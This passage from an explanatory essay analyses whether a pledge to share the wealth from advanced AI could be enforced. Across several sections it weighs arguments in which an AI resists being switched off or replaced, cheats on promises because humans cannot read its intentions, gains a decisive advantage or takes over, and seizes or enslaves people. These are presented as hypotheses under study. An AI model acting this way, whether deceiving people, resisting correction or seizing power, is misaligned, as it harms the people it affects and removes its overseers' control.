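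Some sacrifices would not reassure a government's rivals. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained government. It is worth 150 to an aggressive one, which would gain another 100 by plundering its rivals afterwards. If the restrained government gives up 40 to show good faith, the aggressive one will too. Unlike the debt settlements in the signalling model, the sacrifice does not help rivals tell the two governments apart, because the aggressive one has more to gain by making it.

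A deposit that the government loses only if it attacks could work better. In this example, a deposit of 120 would make plunder unprofitable. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could run the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The government could try to recapture the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. The right size for the deposit is hard to set, because one that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI.

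Other reasons to keep the promise look weaker. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. A sharing pledge that mostly benefited foreigners would have the same weakness, unlike government bonds held by a country's own savers.

Building the promise into the AI systems themselves would avoid relying on voters. But those systems may help design the next generation, so each generation would have to pass the promise on to the next, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Patell and Guest also warn that a method for making a good principle permanent could do the same for a bad one.

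The problem becomes easier if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would want to abuse it. The government then has to persuade them only that attacking is not worth the risk, and perhaps only until they can catch up. But even if it succeeds, it has promised only to leave other countries alone, which is a much smaller concession than sharing wealth with them. A government could keep that promise and still refuse to pay a company's old pledge.

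### When nobody can punish the controller

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a deal with a young AI that people could still shut down. People would let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and in return it would promise to use a large part of the universe's resources to give humanity a wonderful future. The essay argues that people should refuse, because the AI would have no moral or practical reason to keep its word.

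In the moral part of their argument, the MIRI researchers say humans came to value promises because people who deal with each other repeatedly benefit from a good reputation. Evolution could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake, so it gave them a general dislike of cheating. Developers train AI systems by a different process, and the researchers doubt it would produce the same dislike. They expect that even an AI trained to keep deals would end up with a strange version of that goal once it became superintelligent, and that this version would do people little good.

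This prediction is about minds nobody has built, so it could be wrong. It allows that weaker AIs may keep deals, and it applies less to a human controller, who might have an ordinary sense of honor. The United States kept paying British bondholders during the War of 1812, but it was a young country that would need to borrow again, whereas a ruler with a decisive advantage would not.

The practical part of the argument applies to both people and machines. A superintelligence that had won would have nothing to fear from those it cheated, so like a normal government in the last period of Cole and Kehoe's model, it would have no more reason to protect its reputation.

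A young AI might make a promise sincerely, and the mature AI it becomes might still not keep it. The If Anyone Builds It essay treats the young and mature AI as different people, and compares the mature one to an adult who does not feel bound by promises made at the age of four. On this view, the superintelligence is a successor to its younger self. Lenders often hold a state to its old debts by arguing that it is still the same borrower, but that argument will not persuade a successor that does not care about it and does not need lenders.

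People would also struggle to tell which AIs would keep a promise. The essay compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 that would be worth $10,000 if it worked and nothing if it didn't. A buyer who doesn't mind risk should accept if the chance that it works is above 80 percent. But if sellers can tell that he knows nothing about cars, they will offer him broken ones. An AI could likewise see that people can't read its intentions, so it would lose nothing by planning to cheat.

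MIRI's own research suggests that two superintelligences could do better. In a 2014 paper, its researchers described FairBot, a program that can read another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code differs. Each has a reason to be trustworthy because the other can check whether it will cooperate. People cannot inspect an AI this way, and Assadi doubts that AIs could easily inspect each other, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

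### An AI that leaves people enough to keep working

Thompson agrees that an unstoppable AI would not be kind, but argues that it might still limit what it takes. He first considers several equally powerful AIs, each ruling its own territory. If one took everything, people would move some of their production to a rival that took less, so each AI has a reason to take less.

He then removes the rivals. An AI that takes everything this year leaves people with little means or reason to produce next year. Let *S* be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gains in each later year from people who have given up, and *T* what it gains every year by taking a moderate share. With a discount factor of *d*, taking everything is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*) and taking moderately is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Moderation is at least as good if

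*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The AI then takes a moderate share if *d* is at least 0.5. At 0.9, moderation is worth 60, compared with 28 for taking everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies. But an AI may expect humans or a rival to replace it. If it had an ordinary discount factor of 0.96 and an even chance of surviving the year, its effective factor would be 0.48, and it would take everything. An AI that might lose power could therefore be more dangerous than one whose hold on power was secure.

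The AI takes 6 because that brings it the most over time, and it would do so even if nobody had promised anything, so its moderation isn't promise-keeping. Suppose its predecessor had promised people a larger share, leaving the AI only 3 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise would be worth 30, which is slightly better than taking everything but half as good as taking 6. The AI would break the promise and keep taking 6. It would never buy what people produce, since in Thompson's model even repeated theft brings it more than trade. He applies the same logic to an AI that enslaves people, which would feed and educate them if that made them more productive.

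An AI might limit its own power if that encouraged people to produce more. Thompson mentions a fixed tax schedule and a cap on the AI's share as possible limits, and notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own power for this reason. A new controller might likewise keep an old sharing pledge if doing so made people work harder. But it would not have this reason to pay people who produced nothing, even though a pledge to all of humanity would include them.

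The argument depends on human work remaining useful. If people's effort added nothing, a controller who took only a moderate share would collect no more each year than it would still get after taking everything. In the example, *T* would fall to 2, and *d* would have to reach 1, which is impossible. Thompson thinks an AI might still leave zinc mining to people because it had better uses for its own time, but this becomes less likely as machines get cheaper.

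### Getting paid first

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that meets people only once and has no stake in their future. He borrows the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce a surplus, the AI will steal it, so they produce only enough to live on, which is too little to be worth stealing. The AI can get more zinc only by paying people in advance to produce it.

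The AI pays for the zinc if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is its gain from buying the zinc, *I* is its gain from leaving people alone and doing something else, and *β* is its discount factor over the short wait for delivery. If *E* is 10 and *I* is 6, it pays when *β* is at least 0.6. Once paid, people deliver the zinc because the AI would take what little they have if they didn't.

This arrangement is the reverse of sovereign lending, because the stronger party pays first and can easily punish the weaker one for breaking its word. A sharing pledge is risky in the same way as a government bond. The public accepts the development of advanced AI now, and the controller is supposed to pay later, when no one may be able to enforce the pledge. Thompson's model suggests asking for more of the payment while people can still withhold something the controller wants.

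### Whether other owners would object

Assadi gives a reason for not seizing people's property that would apply even if people were unproductive. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could change the law and would win any war. His main answer is that the seizure would frighten every other property owner in the country, and they might stop working and investing. If many AIs owned property, they would have similar reason to worry when some of them robbed humans. He therefore proposes giving AIs property rights, so that they have something to lose.

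He supports this with the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In *48*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, whereas AIs might take it only from humans.

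Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, makes that objection. If humans produce nothing, AIs could adopt a rule that only useful owners keep their property. Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make older ones obsolete too, so an AI that expects to live on its savings would not want a rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful. Even the most capable AIs, which might never become obsolete, could face a strike by the weaker ones. Filan answers that the strongest AIs might instead seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, though both regard this as an open question.

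The history of sovereign debt gives Filan's objection some support. Observers can decide that a default on one group does not threaten them, as American bondholders in the 1790s and the Soviet Union's trading partners did. Assadi has to show that AIs would see humans as owners like themselves. Giving AIs and humans the same property law might help, since a court that ignored one group's title would weaken the other's.

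Assadi and the MIRI researchers also draw different lessons from the treaties the United States broke with Native Americans. The MIRI researchers see them as an example of what happens when the stronger side no longer fears retaliation. Assadi argues that after President Andrew Jackson forced the Cherokees from land that earlier treaties had recognized as theirs, other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously, and that this hurt the United States in later wars. Both may be right, since breaking its word could hurt the United States without deterring it. In Assadi's account, the harm came from tribes that could still fight, and a controller with a decisive advantage would face no such opponent.

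Assadi concedes that a single AI that could defeat humanity alone would have no other owners to alarm and no practical reason not to steal. He thinks this is unlikely because it would probably take a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. For progress to speed up this way, software efficiency must double more than once each time total research effort doubles. He calls estimates of this ratio extremely noisy, and in January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent. He is also chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a stake in AI development going ahead.

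Even if Assadi is right, his argument applies better to property than to promises. AIs that respected ownership would let a charity keep its shares, but they might not feel threatened if one of them abandoned a vague pledge to benefit humanity. Their fear of expropriation would better protect a pledge that already took the form of shares or bonds that AIs also held.

### Small trades instead of one large promise

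The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want to give AIs legal rights, but for a different reason. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, starts from the fact that companies today own their AI systems and can switch them off. A company whose AI shared 40 percent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80 percent, and the AI would want to prevent this. Each side would do best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither tried.

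Humans and AIs could not secure peace by signing a promise, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. A pledge to share the wealth of advanced AI could have the same flaw, because the controller would break the pledge once it became too powerful for a court to stop. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be switched off would also do little to keep the peace, since people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it.

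One proposed solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. For example, people might sell computing power to an AI in exchange for a cancer drug, then make another deal the following week. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. The expected gains from future trades give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Suppose that an AI could gain 50 by disabling humanity, or 4 a year by trading, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.95, trade is worth 80, so the AI would keep the peace. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade is worth 40, so it would attack. If the gain from trade fell to 2 a year, it would attack even with a discount factor of 0.95. As in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, the future relationship must be worth more than what the stronger party could take today.

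This could help a sharing pledge if the controller fulfilled it in small installments and received something useful each time, such as land, energy or people's cooperation. It would help much less if the pledge came due all at once or its beneficiaries had nothing to offer. Even the installments would be more like continuing trade than repayment of an old debt, and the controller would have a reason to give only as much as the next exchange was worth.

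Salib and Goldstein believe people will have something to offer for longer than many expect. They rely on comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Suppose an AI can either earn $1,000 an hour by doing research or make ten repairs in the same hour. Each repair costs it $100 in lost research income, so it gains by hiring a person who will do one for $50.

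That calculation assumes the AI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for $20 an hour, and the copy made ten repairs in that hour, the AI would pay a person no more than $2 per repair, which is too little to live on. A shortage of chips or electricity would make copies more expensive and keep people employed for longer. If copies became that cheap, people would need another source of income, and for many the only one would be the old pledge to share.
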